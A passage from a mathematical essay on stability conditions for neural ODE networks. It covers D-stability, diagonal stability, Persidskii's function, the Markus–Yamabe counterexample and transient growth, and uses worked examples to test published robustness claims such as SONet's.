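The matrix [[1, −2], [4, −1.5]] fails because of its first diagonal entry, while [[−0.25, −2.54], [2.54, −0.25]], which has almost the same eigenvalues, passes.

With three units, the signs on the diagonal no longer settle the matter. Consider three units in a ring, each of which damps itself and drives the next:

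R = [[−1, 0, −5], [5, −1, 0], [0, 4, −10]].

The characteristic polynomial of R is (λ + 1)²(λ + 10) + 100 = (λ + 11)(λ² + λ + 10), so the eigenvalues are −11 and −0.5 ± 3.12i. Removing any unit breaks the ring and leaves a matrix whose eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are all negative. R therefore passes the test for ReLU, which requires every principal submatrix to meet the eigenvalue condition. Under tanh, however, the slopes can be 1, 1 and 0.1. The third row then becomes (0, 0.4, −1), and the characteristic equation becomes (λ + 1)³ = −10. Two of its solutions, 0.08 ± 1.87i, have positive real parts. The slope of 0.1 slows the third unit, which had responded ten times faster than the others, to their speed. The negative feedback around the ring then arrives late enough to reinforce the oscillation instead of damping it.

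So with this matrix, the Jacobian of a tanh network is unstable at some states, but the Jacobian of a ReLU network is never unstable. Checking only the slopes 0 and 1 is therefore not enough to establish D-stability.

### Testing larger matrices

Johnson gave a criterion for D-stability that doesn't use eigenvalues. If A is Hurwitz but not D-stable, then some DA has an eigenvalue iω with ω positive. The matrix DA − iωI is then singular, and so is A − iωD⁻¹. Since ωD⁻¹ can be any positive diagonal matrix, a Hurwitz matrix A is D-stable if and only if A − iE is invertible for every positive diagonal E. This condition still involves infinitely many matrices E.

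The 2019 survey *Unifying matrix stability concepts with a view to applications* reviews finite tests for D-stability and lists the general characterisation as an open problem. Cain completely described the D-stable 3×3 matrices in the 1970s, and Kanovei and Logofet later proved a verifiable criterion for 4×4 matrices. For 5×5 matrices, Burlakova obtained only separate necessary and sufficient conditions in 2009, in the form of many non-linear inequalities. In every dimension, D-stability requires all principal minors of −A (the determinants of its principal submatrices) to be non-negative, with at least one positive minor of each size. Checking this condition directly means computing 2ⁿ − 1 determinants, and R shows that it isn't sufficient.

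An arbitrarily small change to a matrix can also destroy its D-stability, as Hartfiel showed in 1980. For example, [[0, 1], [−1, −1]] meets the 2×2 criterion, but it fails if its first entry rises from 0 to 0.01. With slopes 1 and 0.005, the trace of DA is then 0.01 − 0.005, which is positive. This is a problem for a network whose weights change at every training step.

### Diagonal stability

Diagonal stability is a stronger property that avoids both problems. A matrix A is diagonally stable if PA + AᵀP is negative definite for some positive diagonal matrix P, meaning that vᵀ(PA + AᵀP)v < 0 for every non-zero vector v.

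Diagonal stability implies D-stability by a short argument. Suppose that DAv = λv. Multiply by D⁻¹, then by P, then by the conjugate transpose v*, to get v*PAv = λ·v*PD⁻¹v. Adding the complex conjugate of each side gives

v*(PA + AᵀP)v = 2·Re(λ)·v*PD⁻¹v.

The left-hand side is negative and v*PD⁻¹v is positive, so the real part of λ is negative. The slopes change the size of v*PD⁻¹v but not its sign, so the same P works for every D.

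Every principal submatrix of a diagonally stable matrix is also diagonally stable, which follows from considering only vectors v that are zero at the deleted units. For ReLU, finding one suitable P therefore makes it unnecessary to check all 2ⁿ − 1 submatrices separately.

Finding P is tractable. Khalil reduced it to minimising a convex function, the largest eigenvalue of PA + AᵀP, over diagonal matrices P with entries between 0 and 1. The matrix A is diagonally stable exactly when the minimum is negative. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, and software for such problems has existed since the 1990s. A diagonally stable matrix A also stays diagonally stable under sufficiently small changes, because PA + AᵀP remains negative definite for the same P.

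Some D-stable matrices are not diagonally stable. A 2×2 matrix is diagonally stable only if both diagonal entries are negative and the determinant is positive, which excludes the D-stable matrix [[0, 1], [−1, −1]]. In two dimensions, the only D-stable matrices excluded are borderline cases like this one. In higher dimensions, more than borderline cases are excluded, since researchers have found matrices that remain D-stable after any small change but are not diagonally stable.

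### Persidskii's function

Diagonal stability determines where trajectories go, which D-stability doesn't do by itself because it concerns only the Jacobian at each state. Suppose A is diagonally stable and σ is continuous and strictly increasing with σ(0) = 0, as tanh is. Then A is Hurwitz and hence invertible, so the only equilibrium is the unique solution of Ax + b = 0. The claim is that every trajectory converges to it.

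Put y = Ax + b. If the weights are constant, then y' = Ax' = Aσ(y), and the equilibrium lies at y = 0. Define

V(y) = p₁∫₀^{y₁} σ(s) ds + … + pₙ∫₀^{yₙ} σ(s) ds,

where p₁, …, pₙ are the diagonal entries of P. Each integral is positive unless its upper limit is 0, because σ(s) has the same sign as s. V also grows without bound as y does, because σ(s) stays at or above σ(1) for s ≥ 1 and at or below σ(−1) for s ≤ −1. Along a trajectory, the chain rule gives

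V' = Σ pᵢσ(yᵢ)yᵢ' = σ(y)ᵀPAσ(y) = ½σ(y)ᵀ(PA + AᵀP)σ(y).

This is negative unless σ(y) = 0, which happens only at y = 0. V therefore keeps decreasing, and y converges to 0. Since A is invertible, x converges to the equilibrium.

*Unifying matrix stability concepts with a view to applications* credits this theorem to Persidskii, who proved it for equations of the form y' = Aσ(y). His version allows each unit its own activation function, which need not be increasing. It requires only that σ(s) have the same sign as s and that the integrals grow without bound. Researchers use closely related functions to prove convergence for Hopfield networks, which are recurrent networks with the equation y' = −y + Wσ(y) + u.

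The weaker assumptions help classify SiLU, which decreases over part of its range but always has the sign of its input. But its integral towards −∞ levels off at π²/12, about 0.82, so V no longer confines every trajectory. The argument still works for a trajectory that starts where V is less than 0.82 times the smallest pᵢ, because V can't rise and y therefore stays in a bounded region. SiLU networks therefore have a guaranteed region of attraction around the equilibrium, but no global guarantee.

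Under ReLU, V becomes ½Σ pᵢ·max(0, yᵢ)², which is zero wherever all units are off. Both V and −V' are comparable to the squared length of σ(y), so V and the velocity x' = σ(y) decay exponentially. Every trajectory therefore converges to a point that depends on where it started. By contrast, the trajectory from (1, 0) grew like eᵗ under ReLU with the Hurwitz matrix [[1, 2], [−4, −1.5]], which is not diagonally stable.

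Convergence can be slow when the units saturate. In one dimension, a state that starts at 100 and follows x' = tanh(−x) moves at a speed of almost exactly 1, so at T = 10 it has only reached 90. Another problem is that the defence of Kang and colleagues requires a separate resting state for each class, but a tanh network with a diagonally stable matrix has only one.

### Which matrices qualify

The simplest choice is P = I, which works if the symmetric part ½(A + Aᵀ) is negative definite. Arrow and McManus proved in 1958 that such matrices are D-stable. If A is normal, meaning that it commutes with its transpose, as every symmetric matrix does, the eigenvalues of its symmetric part are the real parts of the eigenvalues of A. A normal Hurwitz matrix is therefore diagonally stable, so for these matrices the stability of A does imply the stability of DA.

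The inference is also correct for Hurwitz matrices whose off-diagonal entries are all non-negative. In such a network, each unit damps itself and either excites the others or leaves them alone. One can write down a suitable P after solving two linear systems, Au = (−1, …, −1) and Aᵀw = (−1, …, −1). The solutions u and w are positive, and pᵢ = wᵢ/uᵢ works. For example, let

M = [[−1, 3], [0.2, −1]].

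The symmetric part of M has off-diagonal entries of 1.6 and an eigenvalue of 0.6, so P = I fails. Solving the two systems gives u = (10, 3) and w = (3, 10), so P = diag(0.3, 3.33). Then PM + MᵀP has diagonal entries −0.6 and −6.67 and off-diagonal entries 1.57. This matrix is negative definite because its diagonal entries are negative and its determinant, about 1.55, is positive.

A version of the Aizerman conjecture holds for this class. In 1949 Aizerman considered feedback systems with one non-linear component. He proposed that if such a system is stable when the component is replaced by any constant gain in some range, it is also stable with any non-linear component whose ratio of output to input stays in that range. The conjecture is false in general. In y' = Aσ(y), the gains are the ratios σ(yᵢ)/yᵢ, which are positive. When A has non-negative off-diagonal entries, the system is positive,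 meaning that a state with no negative entries never acquires one. If A is also Hurwitz, the system is stable for all constant positive gains, and Persidskii's function extends this to the non-linear components, so the eigenvalues of A are enough to determine whether the system is stable for every such activation.

A matrix has negative diagonal dominance if each diagonal entry is negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The connections can have any sign. By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue lies in one of n discs, where disc i has centre aᵢᵢ and a radius equal to that sum for row i. Dominance places every disc to the left of the imaginary axis. Multiplying row i by dᵢ scales both the centre and the radius by dᵢ, so the disc stays on the left. Moylan and Hill proved that these matrices are also diagonally stable. More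 generally, suppose that replacing the off-diagonal entries of A by their absolute values gives a Hurwitz matrix. The previous construction gives a suitable P for that matrix, and the same P works for A, because vᵀPAv can't decrease when the off-diagonal entries of A and the entries of v are all replaced by their absolute values.

These conditions differ greatly in how much damping they demand. For a rough comparison, take 100 units, let every off-diagonal entry be 0.1 or −0.1 at random, and set every diagonal entry to −γ. Standard results on large random matrices give the approximate values of γ in the first two rows:

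| Condition | Damping γ required |
|---|---|
| A is Hurwitz | 1.0 |
| The symmetric part of A is negative definite | 1.4 |
| A is diagonally dominant | 9.9 |

The smallest γ that makes A diagonally stable lies between the first two values, so in this example the repair requires at most about 40% more damping than the original condition. Diagonal dominance is the easiest condition to check, but imposing it would make the network nearly useless, because with slopes near 1 all differences between inputs would shrink several thousandfold within one unit of time.

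### Antisymmetric matrices and a conserved quantity

Antisymmetric matrices lie on the boundary of diagonal stability because A + Aᵀ is zero. Chang and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues of DA are then imaginary for all slopes. We can't tell from these eigenvalues whether a nonlinear system stays bounded, but we can from Persidskii's function V. With P = I, its derivative is V' = σ(y)ᵀAσ(y), which is zero for any antisymmetric A, so V stays constant along every trajectory.

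For tanh, the integral of σ is log cosh, so the conserved quantity is

V = log cosh(y₁) + … + log cosh(yₙ).

Since log cosh(z) ≥ |z| − log 2, the sum of the |yᵢ| is at most V + n·log 2. If A is invertible and b = 0, then x = A⁻¹y also stays bounded. The equilibrium at the origin is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a trajectory that starts at a positive value of V keeps that value and so cannot converge to the origin, where V = 0.

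Invertibility matters here. An antisymmetric matrix with an odd number of rows is always singular, and V then controls y but not x. Take

A = [[0, 0, 1], [0, 0, 1], [−1, −1, 0]] and b = (1, −1, 0).

At x = 0, the velocity is tanh(b) = (0.76, −0.76, 0). Moving in this direction leaves Ax unchanged, because the first two entries of x cancel in the third row. The state therefore moves in a straight line at constant speed forever, while V doesn't change.

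### Building the condition into the weights

One can restrict the weights so that every choice qualifies, instead of testing matrices during training. Haber and Ruthotto use ½(K − Kᵀ − γI), where K is an arbitrary matrix and γ ≥ 0 is small. Up to the factor ½, which rescales the weights, this is A = W − Wᵀ − γI. Its symmetric part is −γI, so P = I works for every positive γ, and V' = −γ‖σ(y)‖². Taussky proved in 1961 that matrices of this form are D-stable. Haber and Ruthotto add the damping to stabilise the discrete layers, and warn that too much of it makes learning ill-posed. The restriction also removes about half the free parameters. With n = 100, the antisymmetric part has 4,950 independent entries, compared with 10,000 in an unrestricted matrix.

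The matrix A = −CᵀC is symmetric and has no positive eigenvalues. In x' = σ(Ax + b), it is diagonally stable whenever C is invertible. Haber and Ruthotto propose it for a different equation, x'' = σ(Ax + b), in which the weights determine the acceleration. They describe that equation as stable for all weight matrices with non-positive real eigenvalues, but that condition is not sufficient. With A = [[−2, 2], [0, −2]], no activation function and b = 0, the second coordinate can oscillate as a·cos(√2·t). This drives the first coordinate at its natural frequency, which adds a term (a/√2)·t·sin(√2·t) that grows with time. Haber and Ruthotto use the same matrix with tanh in a numerical example, and the features do not explode over 5,000 layers, but the eigenvalues alone don't explain that result.

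With A = −CᵀC this resonance cannot occur, because symmetric matrices have no defective eigenvalues. Under tanh, the second-order equation also conserves an energy,

½‖Cx'‖² + Σ log cosh(yᵢ), with y = Ax + b as before.

Differentiating the first term gives (x')ᵀCᵀC·tanh(y), and differentiating the second gives its negative. Haber and Ruthotto note that the weights now depend non-linearly on C, which may make training harder.

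Their Hamiltonian-inspired design splits the state into two parts, u and w, which drive each other:

u' = σ(Kw + b), w' = −σ(Kᵀu + b).

The name refers to Hamiltonian mechanics, in which position and momentum interact in a similar way and energy is conserved. K need not be square, so the two parts can have different sizes. For the joint state (u, w), A is the antisymmetric block matrix [[0, K], [−Kᵀ, 0]]. The conserved quantity is the sum of the integrals of σ over the entries of Kw + b and Kᵀu + b. If K is not square, A is singular, and the state can drift away as in the three-unit example. That example has this form, with K a column of two ones.

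All these first-order designs use P = I and so exclude matrices such as M. One can remove this limitation by writing

A = P⁻¹(W − Wᵀ − CᵀC − γI),

with arbitrary W and C, a positive diagonal P and γ > 0. Then PA + AᵀP = −2CᵀC − 2γI, which is negative definite. Conversely, every diagonally stable matrix has this form: take the antisymmetric part of PA for W − Wᵀ and choose γ small enough for CᵀC to supply the rest of the symmetric part. Training could therefore search the entire class without computing an eigenvalue.

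### The proof behind SONet

Huang and colleagues named their damped antisymmetric network SONet, for stabilised neural ODE network, and offered a proof that it is stable. Each block has two parts, x and z, with the joint equation

(x, z)' = σ((A − γI)(x, z)), A = [[0, −Wᵀ], [W, 0]],

and passes z on to the next block. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes a strictly increasing σ and a small positive γ. It asserts that for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that two inputs at most ε apart produce outputs at most δ apart, however long the block runs.

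The proof is correct that the Jacobian's eigenvalues have negative real parts for this network, although its reasoning fails for general matrices. The next step, inferring from the eigenvalues that the Euclidean length of the state (x, z) never grows, gives a false result with tanh. The result would be true without the activation function, because an antisymmetric matrix only rotates the state and γ shrinks it.

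The smallest case has W = 1, so that A = [[0, −1], [1, 0]]. Let the state be (1, 3) and ignore the damping for the moment. Then A(1, 3) = (−3, 1), and the velocity is (tanh(−3), tanh(1)) = (−0.995, 0.762). Half the rate of change of the squared length is the product of state and velocity,

1·(−0.995) + 3·0.762 ≈ 1.29,

which is positive, so the length is increasing. A damping of γ = 0.1 reduces the value to 0.82 but does not change its sign. The tanh function compresses the larger entry of A(1, 3) more than the smaller one, so the velocity is no longer perpendicular to the state.

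Without damping, log cosh(x) + log cosh(z) is conserved. A trajectory that starts at (3, 3), a point of length 4.24, therefore keeps the value 4.62 and crosses the vertical axis at (0, 5.31) after about 3 units of time. With γ = 0.01, it still reaches 5.26. Huang and colleagues consider two initialisations, including the one used here, z(0) = x(0). For it, they conclude that the length of x(t) never exceeds √2 times the length of x(0), which is 4.24 in this example. By symmetry, the undamped trajectory reaches x = −5.31 a quarter of a turn later, so the length of x exceeds that bound.

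The inequality can also fail with the other initialisation, z(0) = 0. Let W be the 2×2 matrix that rotates by 45 degrees, and start at x = (4.24, 0) and z = (0, 0). W spreads x evenly over two activation functions, while Wᵀ concentrates z in one. When x reaches zero, z has length 5.31, which exceeds the initial state's length of 4.24.

Even a correct bound on the length would not prove the theorem, because it would only limit one trajectory's distance from the origin, while the theorem concerns the distance between two trajectories. Bounding one is equivalent to bounding the other in a linear system, but not here.

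A weaker version of the result still holds. Persidskii's function with P = I shows that every trajectory converges to the origin when γ is positive. Two trajectories that start close together therefore both end up near the origin, and continuity keeps them close during the finite time before that if they started close enough. So for each input, some ε works for all times. But this ε may depend on the input, and the argument doesn't indicate its size, which a defender needs to know.

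The guarantee also requires constant weights within a block. If A and b vary with time, y' acquires the extra terms A'x + b', and V can increase. The growth from 4.24 to 5.31 can then repeat. Suppose the state starts again at (3, 3), without damping, and the weights are A = [[0, −1], [1, 0]] until the trajectory reaches (0, 5.31). Multiplying A by 0.01 then makes all inputs to tanh small, so the dynamics is almost linear and rotates the state at nearly constant length. After an eighth of a turn, the state is at (−3.76, 3.76). With the original weights restored, its length grows to 6.82. Another round brings the length to 8.95, and the factor per round approaches √2, so the state grows without bound even though A is antisymmetric at every moment.

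## If the Jacobian is stable at every point, do nearby inputs stay close?

Nearby inputs can move apart even if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a negative real part at every state and time. D-stability and diagonal stability are therefore not enough to keep them close. They ensure that the eigenvalues of DA have negative real parts for each constant D, but D changes as the state moves through the network.

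To follow a perturbation, take a trajectory x(t) and a neighbour x(t) + v(t). Both solve the same equation, so

v' = σ(A(x + v) + b) − σ(Ax + b).

If v is very small, the right-hand side is the Jacobian times v. This gives the variational equation,

v' = D(t)Av,

where D(t) contains the slopes that the trajectory meets at time t. For a larger v the mean value theorem gives an exact equation of the same form, in which each slope belongs to a point between the two trajectories.

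If D were constant, v(t) would equal e^{tDA}v(0), and the eigenvalues of DA would determine whether it grows. When D changes, one can split time into short intervals where D is nearly constant and multiply the matrix exponentials. But the eigenvalues of a product are generally not the products of the eigenvalues, because the factors need not share eigenvectors. The product can therefore amplify a perturbation many times even if every factor's eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude.

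### Stable eigenvalues and a growing solution

The classical example comes from Markus and Yamabe, and Vrabel (2019), in *A note on uniform exponential stability of linear periodic time-varying systems*, gives its full solution. The equation is v' = B(t)v with

B(t) = [[−1 + 1.5cos²t, 1 − 1.5 sin t cos t], [−1 − 1.5 sin t cos t, −1 + 1.5 sin²t]].

At every t the trace is −0.5 and the determinant is 0.5, so the eigenvalues are (−1 ± i√7)/4, or about −0.25 ± 0.66i. But v(t) = e^{t/2}(cos t, −sin t) solves the equation, and its length grows 148-fold by t = 10.

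One can see why by splitting the matrix into three parts:

B(t) = −I + [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] + 1.5uuᵀ, with u = (cos t, −sin t).

The first part damps v in every direction at rate 1, the second rotates v, and the third amplifies v along u at rate 1.5. Because u turns at the same speed as v, a perturbation that starts along u stays there and grows at the net rate 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If u were fixed, the rotation would carry v away from u before v could grow much.

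In coordinates that rotate with u, the equation has constant coefficients and the two growth rates are 0.5 and −1. These rates, called the system's kinematic eigenvalues, correctly determine whether nearby inputs stay close. But Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design* that finding them is as hard as solving the variational equation.

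A system can also be stable when its frozen-time eigenvalues, the eigenvalues of its matrix at each instant, are sometimes positive. In another example of Vrabel's, the larger eigenvalue rises to 2 and is positive for about a third of each period, yet every solution decays. This is because the matrix is symmetric, so its larger eigenvalue is the maximum growth rate at each instant, and that rate averages −3.45 over a period.

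Guglielmi and colleagues say that asymptotic stability requires the eigenvalues to have negative real parts for all slopes the activation function allows, but that this condition is not sufficient. In *On the prescribed-time attractivity and frozen-time eigenvalues of linear time-varying systems*, Shakouri (2021) states that in general negative real parts are neither necessary nor sufficient. They are necessary only for stability under every possible D(t), since D(t) could stay constant at a value that makes the system unstable. Along a particular trajectory, a network that violates the eigenvalue condition may still damp perturbations.

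### The same failure with activation slopes

B(t) does not have the form D(t)A with a constant A, so one might hope that networks escape the problem. A new calculation with two units shows that they don't. Let A = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], the rotating network of Haber and Ruthotto, and let the slopes alternate between two settings:

- D₁ = diag(0.25, 1), which gives D₁A = [[0, −0.25], [1, 0]].
- D₂ = diag(1, 0.25), which gives D₂A = [[0, −1], [0.25, 0]].

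Both matrices have the eigenvalues ±0.5i, so either setting alone only moves v around an ellipse, and a quarter-turn takes π units of time. Over that time the matrix exponentials are

e^{πD₁A} = [[0, −0.5], [2, 0]] and e^{πD₂A} = [[0, −2], [0.5, 0]].

D₁ and D₂ both have eigenvalues ±i. But applying D₁ for a quarter-turn and then D₂ for a quarter-turn gives the product [[−4, 0], [0, −0.25]], so a perturbation along the first axis grows fourfold while one along the second shrinks to a quarter of its size. An attacker who chooses the direction of the perturbation can choose the first axis.

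Under D₁, v follows an ellipse twice as high as it is wide, so it grows from (1, 0) to (0, 2). At that point the system switches to D₂, where the ellipse is twice as wide as it is high, so v grows again, to (−4, 0).

Weak damping does not stop the growth. With γ = 0.1, the weight matrix becomes [[−0.1, −1], [1, −0.1]], which is diagonally stable, and the frozen-time eigenvalues become −0.0625 ± 0.499i under both settings. If the slopes switch whenever v reaches an axis, a quarter-turn takes 3.30 units of time and multiplies the length of v by 2e^{−0.0625 × 3.30} = 1.63, so half a turn multiplies it by about 2.65. Under this switching rule, the growth stops only when γ reaches about 0.3.

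### Biases that produce these slopes

In the example, D(t) was chosen freely, but a network's slopes depend on its state, so the chosen D(t) may not occur along any actual trajectory. Guglielmi and colleagues express the same reservation about their worst-case slopes.

If the biases can differ from layer to layer, however, some network produces the required D(t). Its biases are b(t) = z(t) − Ax(t), where z(t) is the chosen value of Ax + b. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0 and 0.25 at an input of ±1.32, where tanh is ±0.866. At each moment one component of z(t) is 0 and the other is ±1.32, so the state moves at speed 0.866 along one axis at a time. In the table, A is the undamped rotation matrix, x₁ and x₂ in the last column are coordinates on the planned path, and the small perturbation starts as (1, 0) in arbitrary units.

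| Time | Ax + b | Slopes | State at the end | Perturbation at the end | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to π | (1.32, 0) | 0.25, 1 | (2.72, 0) | (0, 2) | (1.32, −x₁) |
| π to 2π | (0, 1.32) | 1, 0.25 | (2.72, 2.72) | (−4, 0) | (x₂, −1.40) |
| 2π to 3π | (−1.32, 0) | 0.25, 1 | (0, 2.72) | (0, −8) | (1.40, −x₁) |
| 3π to 4π | (0, −1.32) | 1, 0.25 | (0, 0) | (16, 0) | (x₂, −1.32) |

The state goes around a square and returns to its starting point, while a small perturbation grows 16-fold. After a second circuit, the perturbation has grown 256-fold, as long as it remains small enough for the variational equation to apply. No bias exceeds 2.72 in size. With γ = 0.1 and correspondingly longer sides, the perturbation still grows sevenfold per circuit, although the Jacobian is Hurwitz at every state and time.

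The weight matrix never changes, so the network satisfies both the eigenvalue condition and the requirement of slow change. During training, Haber and Ruthotto also penalise differences between the biases of neighbouring layers, which would discourage the jumps at the corners of the square.

The biases in this example were designed to do harm, and there is no obvious reason training would produce them. *A unified framework for Hamiltonian deep neural networks* (Galimberti, Xu and Ferrari Trecate, 2021) provides some evidence on trained networks. It studies a close relative of the antisymmetric design and proves that the frozen-time eigenvalues are imaginary and never defective, but acknowledges that changing slopes, weights and biases can undo the guarantee. Galimberti and colleagues trained 64-layer networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and measured how strongly a small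 change at various layers affected the final state. Throughout training, the amplification stayed between 1 and 17 when each layer had its own weights, and between 1 and 37 when all layers shared weights.

Those are good results for keeping training gradients from exploding, which was the goal. A factor of 37 is less satisfactory for defending a network against attack. The larger figure came from the network with constant weights, so constant weights don't guarantee low amplification, though one training run of each kind isn't enough to establish a pattern.

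### Constant weights and the Markus–Yamabe conjecture

When A and b are constant, the trajectory determines the slopes, so small perturbations in the damped network cannot keep growing exponentially forever. Persidskii's function shows that every trajectory of x' = tanh(Ax) with A = [[−0.1, −1], [1, −0.1]] converges to the origin. As it does, all slopes approach 1, D(t)A approaches A, and every small perturbation decays at a rate close to 0.1.

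That argument uses diagonal stability. In 1960 Markus and Yamabe conjectured more generally that if x' = f(x) has an equilibrium and the Jacobian of f is Hurwitz at every x, then every trajectory converges to that equilibrium. Feßler and Gutierrez proved this in two dimensions in 1995. Their result implies that all trajectories converge to the equilibrium in a two-unit tanh network with the matrix [[0, 1], [−1, −1]], which is D-stable but not diagonally stable.

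From three dimensions on, the conjecture is false. Cima, van den Essen and colleagues found a counterexample in 1997 that uses only polynomials:

x' = −x + z(x + yz)², y' = −y − (x + yz)², z' = −z.

All three eigenvalues of the Jacobian equal −1 at every point, so the origin attracts nearby states. But the solution x = 18eᵗ, y = −12e^{2t}, z = e^{−t} runs off to infinity. Along it, x + yz = 18eᵗ − 12eᵗ = 6eᵗ, whose square is 36e^{2t}. The first equation then gives x' = −18eᵗ + 36eᵗ = 18eᵗ and the second gives y' = 12e^{2t} − 36e^{2t} = −24e^{2t}, which match the derivatives of x and y.

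Because of this counterexample, a designer with three or more units cannot infer convergence just from a Hurwitz Jacobian at every state, and needs an argument that uses the network's structure, as Persidskii's does. The counterexample does not have the form σ(Ax + b), so it is not an example of a network failing to converge.

Even where the conjecture holds, it concerns only where trajectories end up, not how far apart they are at time T.

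### Phase drift in the rotating network

Without damping, trajectories never settle, and constant weights permit a slower kind of separation. Take x' = tanh(Ax) with A = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], or

x₁' = −tanh(x₂), x₂' = tanh(x₁).

Each trajectory follows a closed orbit because log cosh(x₁) + log cosh(x₂) is conserved. In the linear system, every orbit takes 2π units of time. Under tanh, no coordinate can move faster than 1, so larger orbits take longer. Galimberti and colleagues prove that the period increases with the conserved quantity. Two inputs on neighbouring orbits therefore drift out of phase.

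The period of an orbit that crosses the horizontal axis at (r, 0) is exactly 4K(tanh r), where K is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind, which also gives the period of a pendulum. For large r the period is close to 4(r + 0.69). It is 14.81 at r = 3 and 0.039 longer at r = 3.01.

Suppose that one input starts at (3, 0) and another at (3.01, 0). Each time the first returns to its starting point, the second has fallen behind by another 0.039 units of time, which at a speed of about 1 is also the extra distance:

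| Circuits | Time | Distance between the trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 148 | 0.40 |
| 188 | about 2,800 | about 6 |

After 188 circuits the two states are on opposite sides of the orbit, 600 times as far apart as at the start. So the rotating network roughly preserves distances over ten layers, but not at every depth.

Galimberti and colleagues conclude from this drift that gradients can explode, because the gap eventually becomes as wide as the orbit, however small it was at the start. This is correct as depth goes to infinity, but the gap grows linearly, not exponentially as "explode" suggests. A perturbation ten times smaller takes ten times as long to reach the same gap. Over T = 10, the perturbation in the table grows only about threefold. Phase drift rules out a growth bound that holds for every depth, but it matters little for a network of moderate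 depth.

The example also disproves a conjecture by Chang, Chen and colleagues in *AntisymmetricRNN* (2019) that gradients don't explode if the weights are constant and the state changes slowly enough. Galimberti and colleagues multiply the right-hand side by a small number ε, which makes the state move arbitrarily slowly. The orbits stay the same but take 1/ε times as long, so the same drift appears later.

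### How slow is "sufficiently slow"?

Theorems that make the proviso precise do exist. Vrabel quotes one that goes back to work by Desoer, Coppel and Rosenbrock. Let B(t) be an n×n matrix that changes continuously, with norm below M and all eigenvalues to the left of −α at all times. Then v' = B(t)v is exponentially stable if

‖B'(t)‖ < α^{4n−2} / ((2n − 1)M^{4n−4}).

Continuity is essential. In the switching example B'(t) is zero except at the jumps, yet the perturbation grows without limit.

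One way to prove results of this kind starts by solving BᵀP + PB = −I for a positive definite matrix P at each moment. If B were constant, vᵀPv would decrease at the rate ‖v‖². When B changes, P changes too, which adds the term vᵀP'v to the derivative of vᵀPv. If B changes slowly enough, this term stays smaller than ‖v‖², so vᵀPv still decreases.

For the Markus–Yamabe system, n = 2, α = 0.25 and M = 1.78, so the theorem permits a rate of change of about 0.000008. The actual rate is 1.5. The theorem is also much stricter than necessary. If one slows the rotation of u to a speed ω, the growing solution disappears once ω falls below 0.29, which corresponds to a rate of 0.44. (It disappears above 1.71 as well, because the amplifying direction then outruns the perturbation.)

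For the two-unit network with γ = 0.1, the values α = 0.0625 and M = 1.005 give a permitted rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸. At that rate, moving the slopes from one setting to the other would take nearly 40 million units of time. Adding units makes the requirement far stricter, because n is in the exponent. With 64 units, M = 1 and a generous α = 0.5, the permitted rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹, which is too low for any trained network to meet in any useful sense.

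Several of the designs in question fall outside the theorem altogether:

- An undamped antisymmetric matrix has imaginary eigenvalues, so α = 0 and the theorem permits no change at all.
- A ReLU network's slopes jump whenever a unit switches on or off, and any unit that is off contributes an eigenvalue of zero.
- A tanh network has slopes arbitrarily close to zero unless something confines its state, so no single α works for all inputs.

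Slowing the whole network down doesn't help either. Multiplying the right-hand side by a small ε scales α and M by ε, and scales both the permitted and actual rates of change of the Jacobian by ε². The Jacobian's rate of change matters relative to how fast perturbations decay, which is why ε made no difference to the phase drift.

A condition tailored to the damped antisymmetric design is much milder. Let A(t) = W(t) − W(t)ᵀ − γI, and measure the perturbation by V = vᵀD⁻¹v. Since v' = DAv, the slopes cancel in the first term of the derivative:

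V' = vᵀ(A + Aᵀ)v + Σ(1/dᵢ)'vᵢ² = Σ((1/dᵢ)' − 2γ)vᵢ².

So V cannot grow as long as each 1/dᵢ rises by no more than 2γ per unit of time. This limits how fast the slopes can fall, but not how fast they can rise. If tanh slopes obey this limit and all start at or above 0.25, a small perturbation never grows to more than twice its initial length. The rate at which the weights change matters only through its effect on Ax + b and hence on the slopes, so for this design the original proviso restricts the wrong quantity.

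With γ = 0.1, a slope may fall from 1 to 0.25 in 15 units of time, whereas the general theorem requires 40 million. An ordinary tanh network would still often break the limit. For tanh, 1/d equals cosh²(z) at input z, which rises at the rate sinh(2z)·z'. This rate may not exceed 0.2, so at z = 1 the input may move away from zero at a speed of at most 0.2/3.63 = 0.055. Inputs in the two-unit network can move at about 1. A network that breaks the limit loses this guarantee, though perturbations do not necessarily grow.

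## How much can a perturbation grow before it decays?

A perturbation can become many times larger before it decays, even if the Jacobian is constant and all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. This transient growth matters when a network stops at a time T near the peak.

### A 37-fold increase with both eigenvalues at −1

Take the linear system v' = Av with A = [[−1, 100], [0, −1]]. Both eigenvalues are −1. Write A = −I + 100N, where N = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. Since N² = 0, the power series for e^{100tN} stops after two terms, which gives

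e^{tA} = e^{−t}[[1, 100t], [0, 1]].

A perturbation that starts as (0, 1) therefore becomes e^{−t}(100t, 1). Its length peaks at t = 1, where te^{−t} is largest. The perturbation is then (36.8, 0.37), which is 36.8 times its original length. The factor falls to 15 at t = 3, to 1 at about t = 6.5, and to 0.045 at t = 10. With this matrix, a network that stops at T = 1 amplifies some small perturbations 37-fold, although it would damp all of them if it ran until T = 10.

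Whether a perturbation grows at first depends on its direction, and one along (1, 0) shrinks from the start. *Resistive tearing* (2024), a study of instabilities in plasmas, explains how to find the worst direction. The norm of e^{TA} is the largest growth that any starting perturbation can reach at time T, and the singular value decomposition of e^{TA} gives the perturbation that reaches it.

A perturbation can grow before it decays even when the matrix is diagonalizable. For example, the matrix [[−1, 100], [0, −2]] has eigenvectors (1, 0) and (−100, 1), which point in almost opposite directions. The perturbation (0, 1) equals 100·(1, 0) + (−100, 1), a sum of two long vectors that nearly cancel. The second decays twice as fast as the first, so they cancel less as time passes. At t = ln 2 the sum is 50·(1, 0) + ¼·(−100, 1) = (25, 0.25), which is about 25 times as long as the original perturbation.

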